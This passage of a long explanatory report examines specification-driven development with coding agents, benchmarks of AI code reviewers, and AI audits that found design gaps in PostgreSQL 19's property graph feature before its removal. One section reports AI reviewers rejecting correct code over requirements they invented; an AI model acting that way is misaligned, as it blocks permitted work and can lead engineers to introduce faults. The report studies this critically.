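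A written rule can also lead to better tests. In an interview with SE Radio, Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services describes using specifications to guide both code generation and property-based testing. In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for all of them. If the rule is that the balance must never exceed capacity, and the inputs include negative costs, such a test should quickly expose the fault.

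The exercise is small, and its authors chose inputs that the description had left open, so it shows how an ambiguity becomes a fault but not how often this happens in real projects. It also suggests some caution about leaving these choices to a tool. Kiro's *From chat to specs* says that Kiro "identifies and resolves ambiguities upfront". The process pauses for people to review the specification, which matters because a tool could resolve the negative cost the way five of the six agents did.

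### What happens to specifications in practice

The reply to the waterfall objection depends on people revising their specifications. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) examined whether students in a university course did so. Eighteen pairs had one week to build and publish an application with agents. They had to write a dated specification for each part before its code.

The students' projects contained 277 specifications. The results were far from the intended practice:

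- Agents committed 69% of the specifications, sometimes after a prompt of only a few words. The students explicitly marked just 1% as handwritten, and the origin of the rest was undeclared.
- 14% entered the project in the same commit as the code they described.
- Students or agents revised only 12% after implementation had begun, and only one specification explicitly replaced an earlier one.

One pair rewrote its project's history so that its specifications appeared to predate the code. Only 39% of the added lines could be traced to a specification, but this finding is harder to interpret because the course required 100,000 lines of code, and three pairs reached that target with generated code that their applications never used.

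The students rarely made up for this by checking the code. The median student reported reading 30% of what the agent wrote, and fewer than half agreed that they had noticed when it departed from the specification. One recalled that tests kept passing and features seemed to progress while some written requirements had still not been implemented.

These results probably make specification-driven development look worse than it would in a professional team. The project lasted only a week, which left little time for requirements to change, and its target of 100,000 lines rewarded volume over careful review. Most of the students had little or no experience writing specifications for agents. The study still shows that requiring specifications doesn't ensure that anyone thinks them through or keeps them current.

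The evidence from professional experience is mostly anecdotal. *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (OrangeLoops, 2026) describes a software company's use of Spec Kit with Claude Code to build a server and a first version of a mobile application. The agent worked through 195 tasks and generated the code in about two hours. Testing, integration debugging, filling the database with initial data, senior review and stabilisation then took four days. The specification may have shortened this work, but it didn't remove the need to find problems by running the parts together.

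An engineer at Vendict, a small startup, makes a stronger claim for planning in LeadDev's *Your SDLC is your context engineering* (2026). Vendict had rebuilt its development process around agents. For changes that need real design work, the team writes a specification of the intended behaviour and a separate implementation plan, and different people review each. After almost a month, the engineer reported that "almost every critical issue comes from the specification itself" and from insufficient planning, not from the code.

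The article gives no counts and doesn't define a critical issue. Its claim suggests that better planning would prevent serious problems, but these problems occurred in a team that already wrote and reviewed specifications. Vendict also has separate agents design tests and analyse failures, so it may catch many coding errors before anyone would call them critical. In FeatureArc, by contrast, agents often got behaviour wrong even when the written requirements had stated it explicitly.

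### The missing comparison

No controlled experiment appears to have compared document-first and build-first work with agents on the same changes to a large codebase. According to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, it is unknown whether the promised benefits appear outside demonstrations by the tools' makers. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), which offers 40 practices for writing and reviewing specifications, calls for benchmarks of how agents interpret and act on such guidance. The closest experiment is a test with planted bugs in Garg's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026), but it compares specifications with AI review, not two ways of building a feature.

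Agents' own plans made little difference in SlopCodeBench, but a written specification helped the teams in the sepsis experiment. Neither experiment measured how many affected code paths, database objects and interfaces each approach missed.

A fair comparison would give two groups the same model and the same features to add to an existing program. One group would write a specification, have a person review it and check it against the code before implementation. The other would build immediately, run the result and revise it. The researchers would count what each group missed, using a hidden list of the places each feature affects, and track faults that appeared only when someone later extended the feature. Both groups would also need the same amount of auditing, because 31 extra audit passes might help the build-first group just as much.

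## How many faults does automated review catch, and which kinds?

The best AI reviewers in a recent test found about a third of the known faults in code changes that they read but didn't run. Reviewers catch faults much more reliably when the evidence is in the changed lines than when the fault depends on an unwritten rule or on code that the change should have included. Adding reviewers helps less than you might expect, because they tend to miss the same faults.

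### A test built from bugs that engineers later fixed

To measure what an AI reviewer catches, researchers need code changes with known faults. The reviewer's recall is the share of those faults that its comments identify. Its precision, the share of its comments that describe real faults, is harder to measure because a comment that matches no known fault may describe a real one that nobody has recorded.

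In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with bugs that engineers had fixed in open-source Python projects. For each fix, they used git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to trace the repaired lines back to earlier pull requests. They kept a bug only if it led to a single pull request and a model judged that more careful review might have prevented it. This left 584 bugs, and they scored reviewers on a verified subset of 174.

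One bug was in Django's code for altering database tables. When a developer removed an index, Django searched for any index on the same columns. If a uniqueness rule also covered those columns, the search returned two matches and the operation crashed. One AI comment on the pull request that introduced the bug warned instead that some code might not run on Python versions older than 2.7. A human annotator labelled the comment as noise.

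Four models reviewed each pull request from its title, description and diff, once in a single pass and once with extra rounds to criticise and revise their own reviews. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer whose workings Google doesn't disclose. Three other models judged whether each comment identified the known bug, made another valid point or was noise. The table gives averages across the three judges for five of the nine reviewers.

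| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments judged useful | Range across judges for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, revising its review | 33.7% | 72.6% | 41.7–97.5% |
| GPT-5.2, revising its review | 33.0% | 89.8% | 80.4–99.4% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% | 77.8–99.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, revising its review | 21.6% | 68.6% | 38.7–92.0% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% | 58.1–98.1% |

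Gemini Code Assist's comments were mostly useful, but it found only about 14 of the 174 bugs. A reviewer can score well on usefulness by making a few safe remarks, because missed bugs don't lower the score. The usefulness figures are also imprecise, since they vary from judge to judge. A team that keeps a reviewer because developers like its comments could still miss most of the bugs.

The earlier *CR-Bench* study found that pushing a reviewer to find more bugs also produced more noise. In the new study, self-criticism raised both detection and usefulness for all four models, so a team doesn't always have to accept less useful reviews to catch more bugs.

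The one-third figure doesn't apply directly to an auditor that explores the repository or runs the program, because the four models could do neither. They are also no longer the leading models. Removing the Django index in a trial database with the right uniqueness rule would have exposed the crash, but an auditor would first have had to choose that combination to test. OpenAI's Trębacz reports that access to the repository helps significantly, but CR-Bench-v2 has no comparison showing by how much.

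The breakdown by bug type shows no clear weakness at interfaces. Of the two best reviewers, one found 30% of the 19 interface and integration bugs and 36% of the 144 bugs in program logic and structure, while the other found 37% and 34%. They found nearly half of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Three of the 174 were data bugs, too few to support any conclusion.

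The method also leaves out most integration gaps. Suppose an agent adds single-item cancellation to the online shop and forgets to update the CSV export. Whoever fixes the export later will edit lines written years ago, so git blame will point to the old pull request that added them. The reviewers of that pull request couldn't have found the fault, because it didn't exist yet. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well reviewers find mistakes in the code a pull request changes, rather than whether they notice other code it should have changed.

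### Planted bugs are much easier than real ones

Automated reviewers often score far higher on bugs that researchers plant than on real code changes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 50 real pull requests and 100 small code samples with planted bugs, including missing null checks, counting errors and hard-coded passwords. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

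The formula for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 50%.

The fall to 0.066 probably exaggerates the difference. The real samples were pull requests that fixed bugs, and the researchers' program treated every stretch of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Some of those changes may have been unrelated tidying, so a reviewer could score lower for not flagging sound code. It is also unclear from the paper whether the models saw the faulty code or the pull request that repaired it.

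A second test by Kumar and colleagues gives a more believable figure. It used 50 other real pull requests, for which people had chosen 136 comments that a good reviewer should make. Haiku had 33% precision and 41% recall, for an F1 of 0.364, which is still less than half its score on planted bugs.

The researchers call diff size the main predictor of performance, but their data can't separate the effect of size from the effect of sample type. No planted bug came in a diff of more than 40 lines. Of the 102 samples with diffs of up to 50 lines, 100 had planted bugs, while all 48 samples with larger diffs were real. Splitting a large pull request into pieces may help a reviewer, but this experiment didn't test that.

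Four of the five models found no performance bugs, and the fifth found 4.5% of them. In a typical performance bug, a program fetches a list of orders from the database and then runs a separate query for each one. This is harmless with ten orders but can make the program far too slow with a million, and the diff doesn't show how many orders there are.

### Following a fault through several rounds

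Most benchmarks score one review of one version, but engineers usually revise a pull request after comments and resubmit it. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 real reviews averaging 3.8 rounds each. In each round, the model receives the current diff and the discussion so far, and must list the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

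Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the seven models, with an F1 of 0.551. It found 63% of the defects and gave the right state for 80% of those, so it found and correctly tracked about half of all defects. These results aren't directly comparable with those from CR-Bench-v2, because the models could read human reviewers' comments, which should make many defects easier to find. Also, about two-thirds of the defects concerned names, comments, layout, code organisation or missing tests rather than what the program did.

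The table shows how often the models found the main kinds of functional defect.

| Kind of defect | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing checks for errors or unusual states | 65% | 56% |
| Logic and business rules | 65% | 50% |
| Handling of variables, resources and state | 64% | 50% |
| Interfaces between components | 58% | 45% |
| Performance | 54% | 40% |
| External systems and dependencies | 52% | 41% |

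Defects that involve other components were somewhat harder to find than missing checks. Zheng and colleagues also had four programmers sort the missed defects by cause. In 23%, the model had failed to follow a dependency into another file or to detect the effect of a local change elsewhere. In 25%, it had stopped tracking a defect from an earlier round, and in 15% it had treated a partial fix as complete.

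For a team that relies on a reviewer to decide when a change is ready, the worst tracking error is calling an open defect resolved, which made up 16% of tracking errors. The most common, at 38%, was reporting a resolved defect as new, which wastes time but doesn't let a bug through. Most models also became less accurate as the discussion grew. Haiku's F1, for example, fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.48 in the seventh.

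Using a fresh reviewer for each round would avoid some of this confusion, but would also lose the history that explains why the team had accepted unusual code. Giving the new reviewer a short list of open defects might preserve the important parts of that history, but MCR-Bench doesn't test this.

### Rules that aren't in the code

A reviewer needs some account of the correct behaviour to recognise a fault. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that without a specification, AI review becomes circular because the reviewer compares the code with itself. Three small experiments tested this idea. Each used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each model reviewed every function five times.

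The first experiment used five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them in every run. The strongest version of the argument is therefore wrong, because a model can use what it learned in training as a specification when the correct rule is common knowledge.

In the second experiment, the bugs broke conventions in fields such as insurance and finance. Claude found three of the five bugs in all five runs, a fourth in four runs, and the fifth in none. The fifth was in a function that estimates interest rates between two known dates. The code interpolated linearly, but the market convention requires a logarithmic method. In every run, Claude raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the calculation correct.

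The third experiment used four reviewers, two of them built on Anthropic models:

| Rule that the bug broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How electricity bills are calculated | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| When the gas industry's trading day begins | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| How to verify a ship's identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
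| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

The aircraft bug swapped the two reserve times, and in every run Claude wrote that the swapped values were the official rule. Using a different model did not help on the medical rule, where all 20 reviews missed the bug.

Detection depended heavily on small clues in the code. Amazon Q at first found the gas bug in all five runs, but it found the bug in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line that loaded a tool for date arithmetic. In an early version of the second experiment, comments stated the correct conventions, so the reviewer only had to compare each comment with the code below it. Zietsman replaced those comments with neutral ones. A team that writes its rules beside the code can let a reviewer find faults that would be invisible from the code alone, because the code will contradict the rules.

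These experiments cover only 15 bugs, and Zietsman chose them to test the argument, so the percentages don't measure how often such faults occur in real software. Tests written from specifications caught every bug, but the person who wrote them knew exactly where each bug was. Still, most of the rules in these experiments were public. The online shop's rule that cancelled items earn no loyalty points might not appear in any published text, so a model would be even less likely to have learned it.

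Automated reviewers also reject correct code because of requirements they have invented. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) examined why models rejected correct programs, and unstated requirements were among the four most common reasons for all five models. An engineer who acts on such a comment can introduce a fault.

A team can settle unwritten rules before the agent writes any code, as UT Austin's slides on the rate limiter recommend. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a process at Salesforce in which agents answer questions from the repository when they can and refer the remaining decisions to people. On one feature, the only question that reached a person was whether the program should clear a whole text field or keep any fixed text when a user disconnects the field from its data source. The team chose to clear it,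 which contradicted an assumption in the draft specification. If nobody had asked, a later reviewer could have checked the code against that assumption and found nothing wrong. The account covers two pieces of work by the company's own team, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

### Why three reviewers aren't three times as good

How much a team gains by adding reviewers depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose three reviewers each miss two-thirds of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If they always miss the same faults, the chance is still 67%.

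In Every's *I Stopped Reading Code. My Code Reviews Got Better* (2026), an engineer describes running 13 specialised AI reviewers on a change that touched 27 files and moved email signatures from one database table to another. The reviewers found a critical bug that he says he would have missed. If 13 reviewers each independently caught a third of the faults, together they would miss only about 0.5%, but finding one bug doesn't show how close his reviewers came to that rate.

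In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured the effect of repeated review. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and GPT-5.6-terra reviewed them without running them. Hidden tests showed that 110 of the functions were faulty, although all 110 had passed the tests that the reviewer could see. One review caught 10.7% of the faulty functions on average. Eight reviews together caught 30.0%, about as many as three independent reviews would have caught. Eight independent reviews would have caught about 60%. Part of the shortfall arises because some faults are harder to find, as with RAIM's five designs.

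Using different models caught more faults but also raised many more false alarms. Twenty reviews by three groups of models caught 48.2% of the faulty functions and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. The eight reviews by GPT-5.6-terra flagged only 16.0% of the correct ones. If 20 of every 100 functions were faulty, the eight reviews would catch 6 of them and wrongly flag about 13 correct functions. The twenty reviews would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 29.

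A better instruction can achieve as much as many extra reviews. When Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, recall rose by 31 percentage points and false alarms by 21. All twenty reviews missed the same 57 faulty functions, and two AI raters judged that 44 of these failed on behaviour the written description didn't settle. One rater was the agent that had run the study, so this judgement needs independent confirmation.

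*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. The models reviewed 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. When Claude did both reviews, 52% of the errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 37–46% when one review came from another company's model.

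Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Much of that gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the model's original output, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

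Models from different companies may never make fully independent errors. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. So as AI reviewers improve, a single reviewer may catch more faults, but adding a second may help less.

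Combining a model with an ordinary checking program can work much better. In another of Dong's experiments, a program that applied documented rules found 92 of 140 faulty items of scientific data, and a model found 65. Together they found 112, close to the 114 or so expected if their misses were independent. In a third experiment, a program compared the figures in scientific reports with the files they came from. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in both the report and its files. The model flagged 23 of those 25.

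Dong planted the faults in the data, so real faults may be less evenly divided between the two methods. Even so, a shop that already has two AI reviewers would probably gain more from a program that recalculates every order total than from a third AI reviewer.

### What a machine can prove and what a diff leaves out

For some properties, AI can now provide much stronger evidence than a review. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, not only the inputs that somebody tests.

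EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. They establish that the programs end normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer writes into the code for the computer to check. A library could meet all these guarantees and still always return the wrong answer.

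An assertion can also express a business rule. If the shop's engineers assert that an order's total equals the sum of its items, a program can check the rule on every run, and a proof could in principle cover every order. But someone first has to state the rule and decide whether "items" includes cancelled ones.

Some possible faults in single-item cancellation are much easier to catch than others. If the new code subtracts the wrong item's price, the mistake is in the diff, and a reviewer has a reasonable chance of noticing it. A test or a proof can determine whether the code crashes on an order with no items. If cancelled items still earn loyalty points, a reviewer is likely to approve the code unless the shop has written down that they shouldn't.

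The forgotten CSV export is even harder to catch, because it isn't in the diff. A reviewer with access to the whole repository could look for it, but none of these benchmarks measures how often reviewers find such omissions. Before showing a fresh agent the diff, the shop could ask it to list every program that reads the order table, then compare that list with the files that changed. That would at least make the reviewer look for missing changes instead of judging only the lines in the diff.

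## What did AI audits find in PostgreSQL 19 after years of human design?

AI audits of PostgreSQL 19 found serious integration gaps in a feature that people had spent two years developing and reviewing. The project removed the feature sixteen days after the first audit. Models found many of the faults, but developers found some of the most important ones by reading the code, and a developer explained why there were so many. Nobody knows how many faults the feature had, so the audits' detection rate can't be calculated and compared with the benchmark figure of about a third. However, the audits looked for integration gaps, which those benchmarks mostly leave out.

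### A new kind of object in an old database

PostgreSQL, the database that pgrust's author rebuilt in Rust, is open-source software whose developers review one another's changes on a public mailing list. It records the structure of a database in a set of tables called the catalog. When someone creates a table, PostgreSQL adds rows to the catalog that record the table's name, its columns and their data types. The backup program pg_dump reads the catalog and writes the commands that would rebuild the database. It has to put those commands in a workable order, since a view can't be created before the tables it reads.

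A property graph lets users query ordinary tables as a network. Its vertices are things, such as the online shop's customers and products, and its edges are the connections between them, such as purchases. Each vertex or edge has labels, such as "customer", and a label can have properties, such as a name or an email address. An analyst could ask which products the buyers of a particular lamp also bought, without working out how to join the tables. The graph holds no data itself. According to the commit message reproduced in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19*, it acts like a view in many ways, and PostgreSQL rewrites each graph query as a standard one.

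Peter Eisentraut posted a prototype of SQL property graph queries in February 2024, based on a part of the SQL standard published in 2023. By January 2026 the work had grown to about 14,800 added lines across 118 files, according to pgweekly's *SQL Property Graph Queries (SQL/PGQ)* (2026). The project's review record, PostgreSQL Commitfest's *SQL Property Graph Queries (SQL/PGQ)*, lists a second author (Ashutosh Bapat), four reviewers and at least seven rounds of review. Eisentraut added the feature to PostgreSQL on 16 March 2026, about three weeks before the deadline for new features in version 19.

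A new kind of object also affects code that has nothing to do with graphs:

| Existing part of PostgreSQL | What it must handle once graphs exist |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Someone deletes a table that a graph uses |
| Backup | pg_dump must recreate a graph after every table, type and function it needs |
| Permissions | A user may have rights to the graph but not to the tables beneath it |
| Locking | One session may change a graph or its tables while another is querying them |
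| Views | Someone removes a property that a view reads |

Every row belongs to the feature's impact set. The SQL standard was little help in finding these places because it specifies how the graph commands should behave, not which of PostgreSQL's internal functions have to handle graphs.

### A side question and a short AI review

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, was working on an unrelated change on 22 August when some of the graph code struck him as odd. In *PGQ catalog representation and pg_dump support*, Freund (2026) told the feature's developers that he knew little about it and asked whether pg_dump tracked everything a graph depends on. It didn't, because it looked up the dependencies of a graph's vertices and edges but not those of its properties. When Freund built a graph with a property whose type came from another table, pg_dump wrote the command that creates the graph before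 the command that creates the table, so restoring the backup would have produced an error.

Less than an hour after his first email, Freund posted the results of a "short AI review" by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The review found six more faults in how PostgreSQL recorded and followed a graph's dependencies. After a brief look, he thought all six were valid.

One of them let users break views. A view can read a property from a particular label, but PostgreSQL recorded only that the view depended on a property of that name somewhere in the graph. If another label had the same property, a user could remove the property from the label the view was reading. The view still existed, but every query on it failed. Another fault made some databases impossible to restore. A materialized view, which stores its query results, could query a graph and then become part of the same graph, so each had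 to be restored before the other.

The next day a user, Taha Naveed, reported that pg_dump also failed on any graph with a property that held a whole table row. Andrew Dunstan, another PostgreSQL developer, then ran a broader audit with Opus 5. He confirmed essentially everything reported so far and found two more faults that he considered more urgent. One was that the command for altering a graph never checked that its target was a graph, so a user could run it on an ordinary table and fill the catalog with rows that nobody could read back.

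The other fault could crash the server. To answer a graph query, PostgreSQL tried every combination of vertex and edge tables that might fit the pattern. Dunstan's test graph had four of each, and his query asked for a path of six vertices joined by five edges. Four candidates for each of the eleven positions make 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, combinations. Only four of them form a connected path, because each edge table in the test links a vertex table to itself. A short query like this could use up the server's memory, and almost any user could run one. Dunstan wanted this fault fixed first. It was already known, though, and Bapat later pointed to an existing discussion of it.

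Dunstan also rejected the AI analysis's claims that four of the faults in Freund's AI review would let users get around permissions. He concluded that the faults were real but could not be exploited that way. For example, PostgreSQL could keep using an outdated query plan after a graph had changed, but it rechecks permissions each time it runs a plan, so nobody gains extra access. Another fault depended on replacing a cast (a rule for converting one type to another) or an operator, which only the owner of the type can do.

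The source of the security claims is unclear. Freund's email describes six faults, none of them as a security problem, so the claims may have come from Dunstan's own audit. He also doesn't separate his own checks from the model's. Either way, a developer who had accepted the whole analysis would have treated four ordinary bugs as emergencies.

### The property that outlived its table

The first fault in Freund's AI review takes four steps to reproduce:

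1. Create a table `v` with an integer column, `id`.
2. Create a graph `g` that uses `v` as a vertex table, with a label `l` and a property `p` that takes its value from `id`.
3. Delete the table with `DROP TABLE v CASCADE`. The last word tells PostgreSQL to delete whatever depends on the table as well.
4. Create a table `v2` whose `id` column holds text, and add it to `g` with the same label and property names.

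The fourth step fails with the message `property "p" data type mismatch: integer vs. text`. A query can ask for `p` from several tables at once, so PostgreSQL requires `p` to have the same type in all of them. But `v` no longer exists, and nothing in the graph has an integer `p`. PostgreSQL is comparing the new property with a leftover catalog entry.

A user could instead have altered the graph to remove `v` and then deleted `v` itself. The table compares the number of rows each part of the catalog would then hold for `g` with the number after step 3.

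| Catalog table | Before | After altering the graph | After `DROP TABLE v CASCADE` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements (the vertex and edge tables in the graph) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Properties | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference arises because the commands run different code. A command that alters a graph runs `AlterPropGraph()`, which deletes labels and properties that nothing uses any more. `DROP TABLE` runs `performDeletion()`, the general code for deleting objects. It follows the recorded dependencies from the table to its element in the graph and deletes the element, but never reaches the clean-up code in `AlterPropGraph()`.

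Recording one more dependency wouldn't fix this, because several tables can share a property and PostgreSQL should delete `p` only when the last of them disappears. Bapat found no code in PostgreSQL that deletes an object once nothing refers to it. He thought the proper solution was a new kind of dependency, but that it was probably too late to design one for version 19, so he wrote a stopgap patch that added a special step for graphs to the general deletion code. Sami Imseih, who reviewed the patch, thought it worked but objected that it put far too much graph-specific logic into code meant for every kind of object.

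The same bypass caused at least two other faults. `AlterPropGraph()` makes PostgreSQL discard saved query plans that use the graph, but `performDeletion()` didn't. `AlterPropGraph()` also locks the graph while changing it, but deleting one of the graph's tables changed the graph without locking it. The models found the problem with saved plans, and Freund found the missing lock by reading the code.

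An ordinary test could easily miss the leftover property. `DROP TABLE` completes without an error, and so would step 4 if the new table's `id` column also held integers. To expose the problem, a test would have to delete a table in a particular way, then reuse the property's name with a different type.

### Counting repairs that developers had already made

Meanwhile, PostgreSQL's developers were asking whether other new features were ready for release. On 25 August, in *scary patch contest*, Robert Haas described asking Claude which changes in version 19 were most worrying, judging by the number and type of bugs developers had fixed since the April deadline. Claude put property graphs fifth, with 17 fixes "but lower severity". REPACK, a command that rebuilds a table to recover wasted space, came second with 28 fixes.

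Tom Lane, another developer, was "quite afraid" of property graphs. People were still discussing repairs that would change the catalog, and PostgreSQL doesn't change its catalog's layout within a major version. Lane offered to bet dinner that users would find a fault needing such a change after the release, when they might have to wait about a year for a fix in version 20.

The ranking counted fixes that developers had already made, while Lane was worried about those still to come. A feature with 28 fixed bugs may be sound by the time it ships, and one with few fixes may have had little testing. This weakness came partly from Haas's request for a ranking by past fixes, and he warned that past performance was no guarantee of future results. A different model might also have ranked the features differently. Jesper Pedersen, who replied to Haas, reported that the results of his own AI reviews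 varied greatly by model.

Three features were removed from version 19 at a late stage. Two were fourth and fifth on Claude's list. The third, a pair of commands for merging and splitting sections of a table, was not among the six that Haas posted, though he had left out some runners-up. REPACK stayed in and became a headline feature of the release.

### Trying the feature with everything else

On 2 September Melanie Plageman, writing for the PostgreSQL release management team, recommended removing property graphs. Her main concern was that developers hadn't agreed on what the feature should do, so they couldn't yet decide how to fix it.

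Bapat had raised one such case the day before. Two tables can share a label with a property that the first table calculates with a function and the second takes from a column. If somebody deletes the function with `CASCADE`, the first table loses the property and the second keeps it, which breaks the rule that tables sharing a label must have the same properties. PostgreSQL could refuse the deletion or remove the property from both tables, but Bapat couldn't find a direct answer in the SQL standard. An audit can find a case like this, but somebody still has to decide what should happen. Plageman argued that removing the feature would give developers time to make such decisions for version 20, before any released version depended on them.

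Freund agreed the feature wasn't ready, and doubted it would be ready for version 20 either. He had just found several problems with locking in less than 40 minutes of reading one part of the code by hand. To run a graph query, PostgreSQL looked up the column types of the underlying tables without locking those tables, so another session might change a column halfway through. The command for altering a graph also took a lock that was too weak to make it wait for queries already running. Bapat later accepted that this command needed a stronger lock. He couldn't reproduce any harm from the missing table locks, but agreed that PostgreSQL should lock the tables.

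Freund then ran a second AI review and checked the results by hand. The review found five main faults, each with a script to demonstrate it. One could crash PostgreSQL or make it read memory outside the intended area. Another was a permissions fault that let a user add labels and properties to a graph without the usual check on their rights to the underlying table. A third was the whole-row failure that Naveed had already reported.

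Zsolt Parragi had asked Claude to test each PostgreSQL feature in combination with the others, rather than to review the graph code. A significant share of the problems it reported involved property graphs. On 3 September he posted a list of eight that he believed nobody had reported yet.

One of the eight concerned `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, which reads rows and locks them so that nobody else can change them until the reader has finished. PostgreSQL accepted the command on a graph query but locked nothing. In a test with two sessions, the second changed a row that the first should have locked. A shop that relied on such a query to reserve its last lamp could sell the lamp twice. PostgreSQL's regression tests covered this case but passed because they marked the lock as "ignored". Another concerned foreign keys, which tie a value in one table to a row in another. If PostgreSQL had worked out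 a graph's connections from a foreign key, pg_dump left the graph out of the backup without warning, so the owner might not notice until they needed the backup.

This method suits agents because somebody can list the combinations in advance and each one takes little effort to try. If a database has 100 features, a new one forms 100 pairs with them. An agent could test every pair, while a human reviewer would probably test only the ones that came to mind. Combinations of the new feature with two old ones are harder to cover because there are 4,950 of them. The missing backup is a fault of that kind, since it appears only when someone uses a graph, a foreign key and pg_dump together.

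Parragi had not yet checked the eight faults by hand, and told readers so. Claude had written a script to reproduce each one, which makes them easier to check than a written description would. But a script can only show what PostgreSQL does, so a person still has to confirm that the behaviour is wrong rather than intended. Parragi argued that even if some reports were false, the number of them was significant. That is a reasonable argument for delaying a release, but developers couldn't treat the list as confirmed bugs.

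### A gap in the design

Later on 3 September, Haas explained what many of these faults had in common. When a user creates a graph, PostgreSQL checks that the underlying tables meet certain conditions. Later commands could then break those conditions, and often nothing stopped them. He gave several examples that anyone could reproduce in a single session:

| Condition when a user creates the graph | Later command that PostgreSQL allowed | Consequence |
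|---|---|---|
| A vertex table must have a primary key, which identifies each row | Remove the primary key | Two vertices can have the same identifier |
| Foreign keys must tie the edges to their vertices | Remove the foreign keys | An edge can point to a vertex that doesn't exist |
| Tables that share a label must have the same number of properties | Delete a column with `CASCADE` | A query that used to work now fails |

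In a fourth example, PostgreSQL did stop users from changing the type of a column that a graph used, but only by accident, because the command failed with an internal error about an "unexpected object". Imseih had run into the same error separately.

Some of these gaps can produce wrong answers without any error. Suppose the shop removes the primary key from its customer table, and an import then creates a second customer number 7. A graph query that follows one purchase back to its buyer could find two people, so using the graph to count purchases would give too high a total. Parragi's list included two other ways to get such duplicate results, both of which worked even with the primary key in place.

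PostgreSQL checks the conditions for a few other objects only at creation, and Haas accepted that this can be justified. But developers normally choose those exceptions deliberately and test them. Here he could find no underlying principle, not even one applied inconsistently. He called it a "big design gap" and didn't think the project should add the feature first and try to fill the gap later. Freund was a little more forgiving because PostgreSQL had no real precedent for the dependencies that graphs need. He could have accepted a few such oversights in a feature of this size, but not this many.

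Eleven days earlier, Dunstan had thought three targeted fixes would address most of the faults then known. Haas's explanation suggested that developers could repair every fault on the list without removing the cause. Eisentraut agreed to the removal about an hour after Haas's email. Haas recommended removing the feature from the development version as well as version 19, and on 7 September Eisentraut reported that he had done both.

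After the removal, Bapat expected that once PostgreSQL recorded all of a graph's dependencies properly, nobody would be able to change the underlying tables in a harmful way. Haas doubted it. A dependency can stop a user from deleting a column, but not from adding one. If a graph includes all of a table's columns, PostgreSQL works out the list when the user creates the graph and doesn't update it when the table gains another column.

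Haas recommended a more systematic search. A developer would list everything about a table that PostgreSQL consults when it creates a graph, then ask what happens if each of those things changes later. If a dependency doesn't already block the change, the developer has to block it some other way or make sure the rest of PostgreSQL can handle it. For example, a graph and its table may have the same owner at first, but someone may later give the table to another user. Haas wasn't sure that a backup would still restore correctly after that.

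This is traditional change impact analysis, and it doesn't require running anything. Somebody could have done much of it in 2024 from a written design and a list of the commands that alter tables. An agent could probably do much of it too if asked, but none of the developers described giving a model that task.

### Did the people or the models make the diagnosis?

The diagnosis was Haas's. He doesn't mention using a model for it, and none of the AI findings that developers posted states the general problem. The models did report several instances of it before he wrote. Freund's first AI review, for example, found that a user could delete a cast that a graph's edges relied on, after which graph queries failed. People and models also found different parts of the feature's other faults:

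| Finding | Who or what found it | How far someone had checked it |
|---|---|---|
| pg_dump creates a graph before a table it needs | Freund, by reading the code | Freund demonstrated it |
| A deleted table leaves a property behind | Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Freund looked briefly, and Bapat wrote a fix |
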